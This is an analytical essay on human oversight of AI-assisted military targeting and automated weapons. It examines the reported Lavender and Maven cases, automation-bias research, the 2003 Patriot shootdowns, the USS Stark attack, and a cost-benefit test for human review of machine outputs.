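- **100 targets a day.** This is the reported output of the army's targeting division after automation, up from 50 targets a year. Amoroso and colleagues attribute the comparison to undisclosed sources in the division and do not tie it to one system. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the army's general staff, had publicly made the same comparison before the war, about fighting in 2021. It counts targets produced, not strikes.
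- **About 20 seconds a case.** This concerns Lavender. One anonymous source said that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male.
- **About 10% errors.** This also concerns Lavender, which reportedly sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups, or none. Amoroso and colleagues treat the rate as known, which is too strong for a figure that rests on the same anonymously sourced article.

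In 2024, the Israeli army rejected the account of Lavender. It said that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that the army's rules required analysts to examine each target independently. That requirement does not show how long the examinations took. Without records of the reviews, outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth.

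If the two Lavender figures are right, checking only the person's sex caught very few of the errors. Suppose Lavender wrongly marked 10 people out of every 100, and one of the 10 was a woman. A reviewer who checks only sex removes her and approves the other nine. The reviewer decides on all 100 people but can detect only one kind of mistake.

Little about a suspected militant's home requires a decision in 20 seconds. The pressure that the anonymous sources described came from the organisation. One compared the work to a factory and said that there was no time to examine a target in depth and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Amoroso and colleagues call this lack of time *induced* scarcity, because it arose from commanders expecting people to keep pace with the machine.

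They conclude that the reported practice broke the legal duty to take precautions in attack. They also argue that an army which accepts a 10% error rate accepts that it is virtually certain to hit people it may not attack, and so breaches the rules on distinction and proportionality. The charge about precautions follows fairly directly if the reports are true, because an army could feasibly have spent more than 20 seconds.

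An error rate alone does not prove a violation of the principle of distinction. Every method of choosing targets produces some errors, including the work of unaided analysts, and the law judges each attack by what people knew or could have found out at the time. An error that a few more minutes of checking would have caught is therefore much harder to excuse than one that nobody could have caught.

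### What thorough review costs

Suppose software recommends 100 targets a day. Reviewing them all takes 50 reviewer-hours if each review lasts 30 minutes, but one person can finish in about 33 minutes if each lasts 20 seconds.

If a reviewer can do six hours of careful work a day, the thorough review needs nine reviewers. A commander with only two has 12 hours of review to allocate, and can spend about 7 minutes on every target, or 30 minutes each on 24 targets and postpone the other 76. The commander can also ask for more reviewers or fewer recommendations. Each of these choices has a military disadvantage, but only some of them give up control. If the commander approves the remaining 76 without review, the software has in effect chosen those targets.

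Nine reviewers are few for a force that can strike 100 targets a day, so a shortage of review time mostly reflects how many reviewers the commander assigned and how many strikes the commander wanted. The 30-minute figure is an assumption. A known radar site in the desert might need 5 minutes, and a person in a block of flats might need a day.

The same arithmetic applies to a figure from the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. A commentary in War on the Rocks divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes and gets about 86 seconds per targeting decision. This would be the review time only if one team had handled every target in turn on the day of the strikes. Fifty teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes per target, and staff began preparing the target list before the war. The 86-second figure therefore measures the pace of the strikes and is weak evidence of how carefully anyone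 reviewed them.

### Maven and the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media reported a higher toll of at least 168 children, and the Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died.

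The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. One American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Officers at Central Command, the US headquarters for the region, later created the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to New York Times reporting cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran US school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (2026).

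The site was still classified as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard when it went into the Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) cites several sources who said AI tools such as Anthropic's Claude searched the data during the war and flagged potential targets for commanders. These sources described American operations in general and did not say what, if anything, Claude did with the Minab site.

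Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry anonymously described many small failures to Bloomberg, including, in the words of the article's summary, "an overreliance on artificial intelligence technology." "AI was involved" could mean several things, and the evidence for each differs.

| Possible role of AI | Public evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Software mistook a school for a base | The wrong classification was in the intelligence data before the site went into Maven | No public evidence that this happened |
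| Software helped to put the school on the first day's list | Officials say the site emerged as a recommended target after staff fed it into Maven | Anonymous; the division of work between software and staff is unclear |
| Staff trusted software to catch old data | Officials say some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence | Anonymous; officials could not explain the expectation |
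| Software shortened the time for thought | Officials say Maven cut much of the list-building from hours to minutes | Anonymous; political pressure for a huge opening assault also shortened it |

Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. This is consistent with the officials' account, because software can work as intended and still contribute to a disaster if its users think it performs a check that it does not.

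No official body has publicly established that AI contributed to the strike. The Pentagon has published no findings, although officials say the inquiry has been nearly complete for months. In October 2026, Pentagon leaders planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

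A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had carried out an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. The Reuters account, published in The Straits Times as *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, describes a reckless failure to update the intelligence and to confirm that the building was a military objective, but does not mention AI.

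The Minab case is still informative about approval. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring that humans make the decisions and that AI "is not making lethal decisions". He could be entirely right about Minab, because several people could have rejected the target. Commercial satellite images would have shown them the play markings, which were not hard to interpret. But the officials describe a shortage of time and specialist staff, and no reason to doubt the entry.

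The staff shortage resulted from Hegseth's earlier decision to dismantle most of the units that work to reduce civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. According to the Los Angeles Times, nobody from such a team reviewed the school, although such reviews had become routine. The officials were unsure whether a review would have raised questions about the site, but it would have given someone the specific task of finding out who used the building.

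Even establishing whether software played a part in a strike can be difficult. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that the department said it could not determine whether AI had played a role in 2024 strikes that killed civilians in Iraq. If so, nobody can fully answer for those strikes, because nobody can reconstruct what the reviewers relied on. By contrast, after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, investigators could work out what the analysts had seen and assumed.

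### Losing control before anyone approves

A reviewer can reject a target on the list but cannot consider options the software never showed. War on the Rocks describes this as a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. The reviewer decides whether a particular strike is permissible, when it might have been better to consider whether to strike at all.

In the commentary's hypothetical example, intelligence staff find an enemy commander they can lawfully attack, but he is also in secret contact with people exploring a ceasefire. Under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser says whether a strike could be lawful and a policy adviser says whether it should go ahead. Software that nominates people for their military importance will put this commander near the top of its list. Unless someone has entered the secret talks into the system, the list will contain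 no reason to leave him alone.

Ranking also affects how much scrutiny each target receives. In the staffing example, the two reviewers could examine 24 of the 100 targets thoroughly. If the software ranks by military importance, they will examine the 24 most valuable targets, and may spend only 20 seconds on a doubtful identification in 60th place. If it ranks by how uncertain the identification is and how many civilians live nearby, they will spend the same 12 hours on the cases where a mistake is most likely or would do the most harm. Whoever chooses the ranking therefore controls which targets get a thorough review.

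Estimates of civilian harm can affect who may approve a strike. The proportionality rule requires a force to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and a force that must do this quickly for many targets can express the harm as a number. If 20 people live in a building and a weapon would kill each of them with a probability of 15%, the expected number of deaths is 3. If the force requires higher approval only above 5 expected deaths, a junior officer may approve the strike.

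An average doesn't show how the harm might be distributed. Three expected deaths could mean that three people will almost certainly die, or that there is a one-in-ten chance of killing 30. Both cases appear on the screen as 3, though many commanders would want to treat them differently.

The estimate of civilian deaths also depends on how the target was classified. If a database records a school as a military building with no civilians inside, the estimate is zero and the strike passes any threshold. The estimate officers had for Minab, if they had one, is not publicly known. But such an error would make both the target identification and the proportionality check wrong, because both rely on the same database entry.

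Expected civilian deaths from separately approved strikes can also add up to a total that no one approved. If a force approves 100 strikes that are each expected to kill 3 civilians, it expects to kill 300. The law applies the proportionality rule to each attack, but a political leader might reasonably want to know the total.

Finally, the software can count expected deaths, but it has no comparable unit for the military advantage those deaths must be weighed against. A fixed threshold of 5 therefore applies equally to a minor supply store and a missile battery, unless someone sets a different threshold for each. Whoever sets the threshold makes part of the legal judgment in advance, possibly for hundreds of strikes. Experts told Lyngaas that software is not ready to judge how much civilian harm is acceptable, and that people should never hand over this judgment.

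The numbers are still useful, because investigators can compare a written estimate of 3 deaths with what happened and correct the method, which they can't do with a commander's unrecorded hunch. Thresholds can also protect civilians by forcing an officer to stop and get a second opinion. But an officer may treat a result below the threshold as proof that the strike is proportionate, when it shows only that nobody required a second opinion.

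### Can the tools leave more time for judgement?

The military case for these systems starts with the manual work they can replace. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems to complete a strike. Copying data this way requires little judgment and gives people many chances to make mistakes. If software does it, officers can in principle compare more evidence and spend longer thinking about it.

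Minab supports both this argument and the critics'. The analyst's 2019 remarks about the site were in a system that the targeting staff did not use. A program that compared each database entry with recent images and other analysts' notes might have prompted a reviewer to look again. Targeting experts have suggested automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*.

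Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the source is anonymous and did not say how many errors it caught or missed. The function could also worsen the problem the officials described. Staff had expected Maven to flag old data when they had no good reason to. Now that they have one, they might look less carefully for the errors it misses.

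A War on the Rocks commentary suggests going further and using an AI critic to challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. The critic would need its own sources, because if it used the same outdated database, it would probably misidentify the school as a base too. The commentary concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves, which is the problem Amoroso and colleagues raised about nuclear warning.

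The Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 anticipates that AI will corroborate target data by comparing it across several platforms, and will increase the tempo of operations. It tells forces to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and it keeps commanders responsible for following the law. It says ethical guidelines are necessary but does not provide them. In June the Pentagon announced new AI tools to give commanders options faster, and said that these tools would not select or strike targets by themselves.

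Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). A week later, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reported that Democratic lawmakers had written to defence officials. They feared that the department had put adoption ahead of governance, and that this may have led to faulty AI-assisted operations. Both articles report warnings from critics, not findings about a particular strike.

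Whether faster preparation leaves more time for judgment depends on how commanders use the hours it frees. Suppose ten staff members each work eight hours a day, or 4,800 minutes in total. If each target takes 120 minutes of data handling and 30 minutes of judgment, they can process 32 targets a day. If software then cuts data handling to 5 minutes per target, they could still process 32 targets and spend 145 minutes judging each one, nearly five times as long as before, or they could keep judgment at 30 minutes and process 137 targets.

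Under the second choice, staff give each target as much thought as before, but they make more mistakes if the error rate stays the same. If 2% of approved targets are wrong and the staff approve everything they process, errors rise from about one every day and a half to nearly three a day. A commander under pressure may also cut the 30 minutes. In February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

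## How does over-reliance arise, and how strong is it?

The staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence may have taken the lack of a flag as a sign that the data were current. This would be *over-reliance*, which means trusting a system more than its reliability in the given conditions warrants. *Automation bias* is narrower because it also requires people to discount evidence against the system, whether the system gave a wrong output or gave no alert.

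### Three ways to rely too much and one way to rely too little

Researchers call it an error of *commission* when people act on a wrong output, as when a reviewer approves a "rocket launcher" that the video shows to be a crane. In an error of *omission*, people miss something because the system did not flag it, as when a jammer's operator sees an empty threat display and disregards a lookout shouting about a missile.

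*Complacency* means people stop monitoring the system. It can last for months without consequences, because as long as the display is correct, an operator who doesn't check it gets the same results as one who does. The opposite failure is *disuse*, or ignoring a system that is right. For example, an operator who has heard fifty false missile alarms may ignore a real one.

A single crew can make several of these mistakes in one evening, and correcting one can make another worse. For example, a more sensitive alarm misses fewer threats but produces more false alarms, which encourages disuse.

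### What the experiments found

The best-known experiment comes from Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students flew a simple flight simulator and watched gauges for irregularities. Some also had a computer that monitored the gauges, announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the computer was very reliable but imperfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the computer failed to announce an event, they responded to it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the computer. When the computer gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, they followed it about 65% of the time.

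These effects are large, but they do not show that the students would have done better without the computer. Suppose people respond to every event the computer flags and to 59% of those it misses. They will catch more events than unaided people, who catch 97%, as long as the computer misses fewer than about 7%. With a computer that misses 2%, they would catch just over 99%. This advantage is less secure in war, because an opponent can look for events that the system misses and produce more of them, for example by using a radar mode that is not in the emitter library.

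In a follow-up experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that omission errors came from lapses in vigilance, while commission errors came from a failure to consider other information, combined with a belief that the computer's judgment was superior. A louder alarm may therefore do little to help an operator who already believes that the computer knows better.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured complacency more directly. Volunteers steered, managed fuel and monitored an automated routine meant to detect engine problems. They noticed about a third of the routine's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. People who only had to watch the routine caught nearly all its failures, so complacency seems to depend on competing work as well as on trust.

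Professional experience does not eliminate over-reliance. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) put airline pilots in a simulator and observed errors of both omission and commission. Some pilots later remembered seeing confirming evidence that had never appeared. Such false memories matter for inquiries, which often depend on what operators recall.

Cummings (2004) applied this research to military command in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*. She argued that people given a computer-generated answer tend not to look for evidence against it, and that time pressure can make this worse. Her paper, which mostly discusses earlier work, supports this explanation but does not establish how often a targeting officer would make the mistake.

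In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from either a person or an AI system, and could then change their answers. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Over-reliance was greatest among people with a little knowledge of AI and levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore leave officers in the group most prone to over-reliance. However, Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to learn about AI, so something else about the knowledgeable participants, such as their general education, may explain the difference.

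Recent experiments with serving personnel are rarer and smaller. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 U.S. Army aviators on simultaneous cockpit-like tasks while software estimated their workload. When an aviator's workload became too high, the software took over a task in some sessions and let the aviator choose whether to hand it over in others. The display sometimes explained what the automation was doing and why.

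When the aviators chose for themselves, their reliance matched the automation's performance better, and they spent less time needlessly watching tasks it was already handling. The handoff method accounted for roughly a third of the variance in the combined trust measures. Explanatory displays increased workload without reliably increasing trust. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the explanation by default and showing it on demand. That is a strong recommendation to base on an experiment with 24 people that tested the sharing of routine tasks. A reviewer who has to catch a wrongly identified target may need the explanation more than an aviator who is handing over fuel monitoring.

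Together, the experiments show convincingly that over-reliance exists among students, members of the public and professionals, but they do not provide a rate that applies to a jammer's crew. Experimenters have to make a system fail fairly often to get enough data. A real system might fail once a year, which probably makes its failures harder to notice. But soldiers have far more at stake than students, which may make them more careful.

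### Why good detectors lose trust

Operators can also rely too little on a system, often for understandable reasons such as frequent false alarms. Suppose 1 in 1,000 radar contacts is a threat, and a detector catches 99% of threats but gives a false alarm for 1% of harmless contacts. Out of 100,000 contacts, it would catch 99 of the 100 threats and raise 999 false alarms among the 99,900 harmless contacts. About 9% of its alarms (99 of 1,098) would be true.

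The table shows how this changes with the detector's settings and with how common threats are. Each row covers 100,000 contacts.

| Detector and setting | True alarms | False alarms | Threats missed | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 99 | 999 | 1 | 9% |
| Perfect detection, 1% false alarms | 100 | 999 | 0 | 9% |
| 99% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 99 | 100 | 1 | 50% |
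| 80% detection, 0.05% false alarms | 80 | 50 | 20 | 62% |
| First detector, but 1 contact in 10 is a threat | 9,900 | 900 | 100 | 92% |

Detecting every threat barely increases the operator's trust, because nearly all alarms come from harmless contacts. Reducing false alarms helps much more, although a stricter threshold also misses more threats. The last row shows that an alarm that is usually wrong on patrol may be usually right during an attack, so peacetime experience can mislead a crew.

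People often respond to unreliable alarms in a way that makes little sense. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that most participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, answering about half the alarms if half were genuine. An operator who matched rates this way with the first detector would answer 9% of the alarms. If they chose which alarms to answer at random, they would respond to about 9 of the 99 detected threats and still waste time on about 90 false alarms.

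An operator's response to an alarm should depend on how long the response takes and what harm it could do. A contact that triggers an alarm has a 9% chance of being a missile, 90 times the chance for an ordinary contact. If each check takes five seconds, checking all 1,098 alarms among 100,000 contacts takes about an hour and a half in total, which is clearly worthwhile. Firing at every alarm would be a disaster.

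### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the rarity of real threats led to the opposite failure. Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, almost certainly succeeding each time. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same period, and Patriot units fired on two of those aircraft, killing three crew members.

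Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about 0.005%, but the same two mistakes were 18% of the 11 engagements. The Defense Science Board noted that the 60 or so Patriot units in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very rare failures could kill someone.

The first victims were the crew of a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. A Patriot battery's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The soldiers queried it using *identification friend or foe* (IFF), a system in which friendly aircraft automatically answer a coded signal, and received no reply. The track now met every criterion for a hostile missile,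 and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included little on the threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

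The evidence on the screen was also weaker than it looked. The software's criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado also met them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the cockpit did not display. The battery could check for encrypted replies, but it had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. According to the Defense Science Board, the encrypted mode had also performed badly in many earlier exercises.

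By a rough calculation, a track that met both criteria may still have been twice as likely to be a friendly aircraft as a missile. The board's ratio of about 4,000 friendly sorties to each enemy missile gives starting odds of 1:4,000 that a track is a missile. The calculation assumes that 5% of friendly aircraft fail to answer the IFF signal, that 1% happen to fly like a missile, that the two are independent, and that real missiles always do both. The failed IFF check then raises the odds to 1:200, and the match in flight profile raises them to 1:2. The nine missiles behind the ratio were ballistic, so the starting odds for an anti-radiation missile were probably even lower.

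Whether this was automation bias depends on what the soldiers could have known. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, and they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. By the test used earlier for displays, Patriot represented the situation to them. They had little contrary evidence to ignore, unlike the students, who had accurate gauges in front of them. "Over-reliance" therefore describes the accident better than "automation bias", and much of that reliance came from doctrine and training.

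The second shooting, on 2 April, killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a U.S. Navy F/A-18. Two Patriot batteries had misidentified his jet as an incoming missile, and soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The evidence of operator error is therefore stronger than in the Tornado case. The public summary of the investigation came out more than 20 months after White's death, according to a Washington Post article reprinted in the AI Incident Database. It did not explain either finding, so nobody outside the investigation can tell how much the software contributed.

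At least one Patriot crew doubted what its screen showed. In another press report in the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a battery, described spurious tracks that appeared as incoming ballistic missiles and left operators wondering whether they were real. The same report describes an American F-16 pilot who received a correct warning that a radar was targeting him, but the warning did not identify whose radar it was. He assumed it was Iraqi and fired at what turned out to be a Patriot battery.

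In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) see accidents like these as part of a broader pattern. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and examined human-machine interaction in four systems involved in shooting down civilian airliners or friendly military aircraft. They argue that automation has turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors, whose remaining tasks are minimal but impossibly complex. The argument is plausible, but studying failures cannot show how often operators fail. That would also require counting the times crews correctly held their fire, which rarely lead to a public inquiry.

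### The attack on USS Stark in 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter mistakenly fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The ship's AN/SLQ-32, the threat-warning system described earlier, had the Exocet in its emitter library.

The system could sound an alarm for an incoming missile, but the main operator had turned the sound off. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he later said that it went off too easily and distracted him from analysing other signals. The false-alarm arithmetic would lead us to expect this. He had not abandoned the system, since he still had the visual display, but he would now notice a warning only if he was looking at it.

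It is unclear whether an audible alarm would have saved anyone. Neither operator saw a missile warning on the screen, and the system's library may have been flawed or out of date. If the system never recognised the Exocet, the alarm would not have sounded even if it had been switched on. But electronic warfare specialists insisted that an operator could hardly misread the symbol that marks an incoming missile. The attack therefore illustrates how false alarms lead people to silence a warning, but it is weak evidence that silencing the warning led to deaths.

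The alarm might also have sounded too late for the crew to use chaff. If an Exocet turned on its radar 10 km away and flew at 300 m/s, the crew would have had 33 seconds. The original investigation, released in censored form (Department of the Navy, 2018), records that a sailor needed about 45 seconds to go outside and arm the chaff launchers. With a warning at 10 km, the crew could have used chaff only if they had armed the launchers beforehand.

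The crew had plenty of earlier warnings. Another American ship, the Coontz, repeatedly radioed that the Mirage was flying a ship-attack profile, and people in Stark's operations room heard the reports. About six minutes before the first impact, a radar operator asked to send the aircraft a standard warning, but the officer in charge told him to wait. Two minutes later the Mirage turned towards Stark, and nobody noticed the turn until the aircraft launched its first missile. A lookout saw the launch, but the watch first took the light for something on the surface.

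The Stark's crew distrusted one alarm but relied heavily on other people's surveillance. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American forces in the Gulf believed that airborne radar and data links gave them a complete air picture. Airborne controllers labelled Iraqi aircraft "strike support general" instead of "hostile". The surveillance correctly tracked the Mirage for about an hour but did not show what the pilot intended.

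Experience had also made the flight look routine. Iraq had flown about 330 such missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. If all 330 flights had been equally able to attack an American ship, the risk per flight was below about 0.9%, with 95% confidence. A risk that low could justify not shooting at the Mirage, but not delaying a radio warning, which took almost no effort. Three days earlier, when a Mirage came within 39 miles of the Coontz, the Coontz's crew had requested identification, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff.

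### Operator error, or faults of design, training and command?

The official findings attribute much less of the problem to the operators in the Tornado case than in the Stark case. The table sorts the main findings by who could have prevented the problem.

| Source of the problem | Tornado | Stark |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Fired within their rules, on weak evidence | Missed the aircraft's turn; silenced an alarm; left two weapons stations empty |
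| Equipment and software | Criteria too broad; IFF fault invisible to the aircrew | Automatic radar tracker broken; emitter library possibly flawed |
| Training and procedures | Soldiers taught to trust the system; little practice with false alarms | Crew wrongly believed they could test-fire the defensive gun only in approved areas |
| Command and planning | Battery lacked its communications equipment; flight routes ignored Patriot positions | Captain and watch officers believed different levels of readiness were in force |

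American investigators concluded that the Patriot soldiers had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). U.S. Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's failed IFF. The British inquiry listed that failure as only one of eight groups of contributory factors. The British account is more convincing because correcting several of the other factors, such as by tightening the software criteria or supplying the missing unencrypted codes, could have prevented the shooting despite the IFF fault. McCarthy's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also analysed the accident as a failure of a whole system of controls.

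The people responsible for Stark disagreed more sharply. Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar* reports that its captain, Glenn Brindel, acknowledged deficiencies in the watch but said that the "radars and electronics did not function as advertised". Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that the Navy's investigator concluded the combat system could have prevented the first hit if the crew had used it properly. Each had an interest in his answer, since Brindel was defending his career and the Navy had dozens of similar ships at sea.

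The Navy's case is stronger on readiness, which did not depend on whether the sensors detected the missiles. The weapons control officer's position was vacant when the attack run began, and the technician who operated the defensive gun had gone to the toilet. The gun stayed in stand-by mode throughout. But Brindel may have been right about the sensors, in which case even a more attentive operator at the AN/SLQ-32 would not have seen a missile warning.

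### What raises or lowers reliance

A heavy workload encourages complacency because people can monitor fewer things, and they easily stop monitoring automation that seems to work. It can also encourage disuse, as when Stark's operator silenced an alarm to concentrate on other signals. In both cases a busy person is saving attention, and the system's recent behaviour largely determines whether they do so by accepting its output or ignoring it.

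A system's past performance can lead people to trust it too much or too little. Steady good performance made the volunteers in the 1993 experiment worse at noticing failures, while frequent false alarms led Stark's operator to disregard a warning. People need to know how reliable the system is under present conditions, and its record elsewhere may be a poor guide to that. Patriot's software suited heavy missile attacks, according to the Defense Science Board, but in Iraq almost everything in the sky was friendly.

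Time pressure gives people less chance to find contrary evidence, but its effect also depends on which action they think is safe. The Patriot crew had about a minute and believed that waiting could kill them, while the Stark's officers had several minutes and worried about provoking an incident with a friendly country. Both crews chose the option they had learned to see as cautious. Commanders can also create pressure, and the reported demands for more targets in Gaza would have pushed reviewers towards approving them.

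Adding a second operator may not reduce over-reliance. In another experiment by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), teams of two were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation did not announce and to follow its wrong instructions, perhaps because each member assumed that the other had checked. Experience helps only if it includes the relevant failures. The Patriot soldiers were fully trained but had little practice at recognising false alarms.

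Rank affects who can act on a doubt. Aboard Stark, the operator who wanted to warn the aircraft needed a lieutenant's permission. The ship's second-in-command, who had authority over the lieutenant, then came into the room on routine business. He did not find out what was happening, so he saw nothing wrong with the response, and the lieutenant might reasonably have taken his silence as approval. One accident cannot establish how rank usually affects reliance, but it shows that a senior officer can appear to endorse a mistaken judgment he has not checked.

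The effect of accountability depends on what people expect to be held accountable for. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 2000 experiment, students made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Among the airline pilots, assigning accountability made no significant difference, but those who felt personally accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. That link is only a correlation, and it may arise because careful pilots feel more accountable.

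Accountability can also make people more deferential. Suppose an officer sees a missile alarm that has a 9% chance of being true, and expects severe punishment for ignoring a real missile but none for firing by the rules. Firing is then safer for the officer's career, even though the target is probably friendly. The inquiries into the Tornado and Stark could reinforce this incentive. The soldiers who followed Patriot's classification had complied with their rules, while two of Stark's officers left the Navy after failing to act. An officer who correctly overrides a system may get no credit, because nobody knows that the override prevented an accident.

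Armed forces could measure how much their crews over-rely on automation by inserting known errors into exercises and counting how many the crews catch. Ordinary readiness figures don't measure this. In *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025) criticize the U.S. Army for still assessing Patriot units' readiness entirely by equipment maintenance and replacement. They attribute the 2003 shootings to excess trust, which is too simple given the British inquiry's other findings. But their criticism of the readiness measure is serious, because a unit could have every radar working and a crew that would fire at another friendly aircraft.

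## When does human intervention improve the outcome?

A Patriot crew trained to question what its screen showed might not have shot down the Tornado, but it would also sometimes fail to fire at a real missile. Whether human review improves results overall depends on how often it prevents a mistake, how often it causes one, how bad each kind of mistake is, and how long the review takes.

### The expected-value test

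*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion for choosing between a person and a machine to detect failures. An engineer estimates how often each would miss a failure and how often each would raise a false alarm, along with the probability of a failure, the benefits of right decisions and the harms of wrong ones. The better choice is the one with the higher expected value.

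With small changes, the same reasoning can compare a machine acting alone with a machine whose outputs a person reviews. Let *p* be the chance that the machine's output is wrong, *d* the chance that the reviewer stops a wrong output, and *f* the chance that the reviewer stops a right one. Let *W* be the loss from acting on a wrong output, *R* the loss from rejecting a right one, and *D* the average cost of the delay that review adds to each output. Review then pays if

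p × d × W > (1 − p) × f × R + D

The left side is the loss that review prevents. The right side is the loss from mistaken rejections plus the cost of delay. If delay costs nothing, the condition becomes

W / R > (1 − p) / p × f / d

The first fraction on the right-hand side is the odds that the machine is correct. As the machine improves, those odds rise, so review improves the outcome only if the reviewer also gets better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, or if wrong outputs do far more harm than missed opportunities.

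The table applies the test to 1,000 outputs in each case, using invented values.

| | Target case | Jammer case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the machine is wrong (p) | 10% | 2% |
| Chance that the reviewer stops a wrong output (d) | 60% | 50% |
| Chance that the reviewer stops a right output (f) | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong outputs stopped | 60 of 100 | 10 of 20 |
| Right outputs lost | 45 of 900 | 49 of 980 |
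| Without delay, review pays if | W > 0.75 R | W > 4.9 R |

The two reviewers are about equally good. The thresholds differ mainly because the jammer makes fewer mistakes for a reviewer to catch.

In the target case, W is often much larger than R. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a fixed radar site, the site will probably still be there tomorrow, but nobody can undo a strike on a school. If W is ten times R, review improves the outcome as long as the average delay causes a loss of less than about 0.56 R, a little over half the loss from giving up a correct strike altogether. Review can make the outcome worse when the target is a mobile launcher about to fire at a city and the likely mistake is hitting an empty lorry.

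In the jammer case, R is usually larger than W. Failing to jam a real missile could lead to the loss of the ship, while jamming the wrong radar in open water may inconvenience a merchant crew for a few seconds. Review would therefore fail the test even if it took no time. If waiting for approval causes harm averaging a tenth of R, W must exceed 14.9 R for review to pass. An operator who lets the jammer run and intervenes only when something looks wrong adds no delay, but can prevent only harm that has not yet happened.

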